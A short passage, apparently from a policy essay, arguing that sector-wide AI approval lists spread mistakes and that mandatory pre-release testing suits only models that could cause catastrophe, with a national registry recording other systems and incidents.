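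A shared list would also spread mistakes to more members. If the sector's body had approved Tern 3.2 based on its 468 repairs, every member could have installed it in the same week. Members should therefore report incidents to one another, and some should wait a month before adopting a new version.

A general legal list makes most sense for the few models that could cause a catastrophe no matter who uses them. The government has a strong reason to require tests before these models are released, because the victims would have had no say in the purchase and no court could undo the harm. For everything else, a national authority could record what exists and what has gone wrong, and leave approval to buyers who can see how the system is used.
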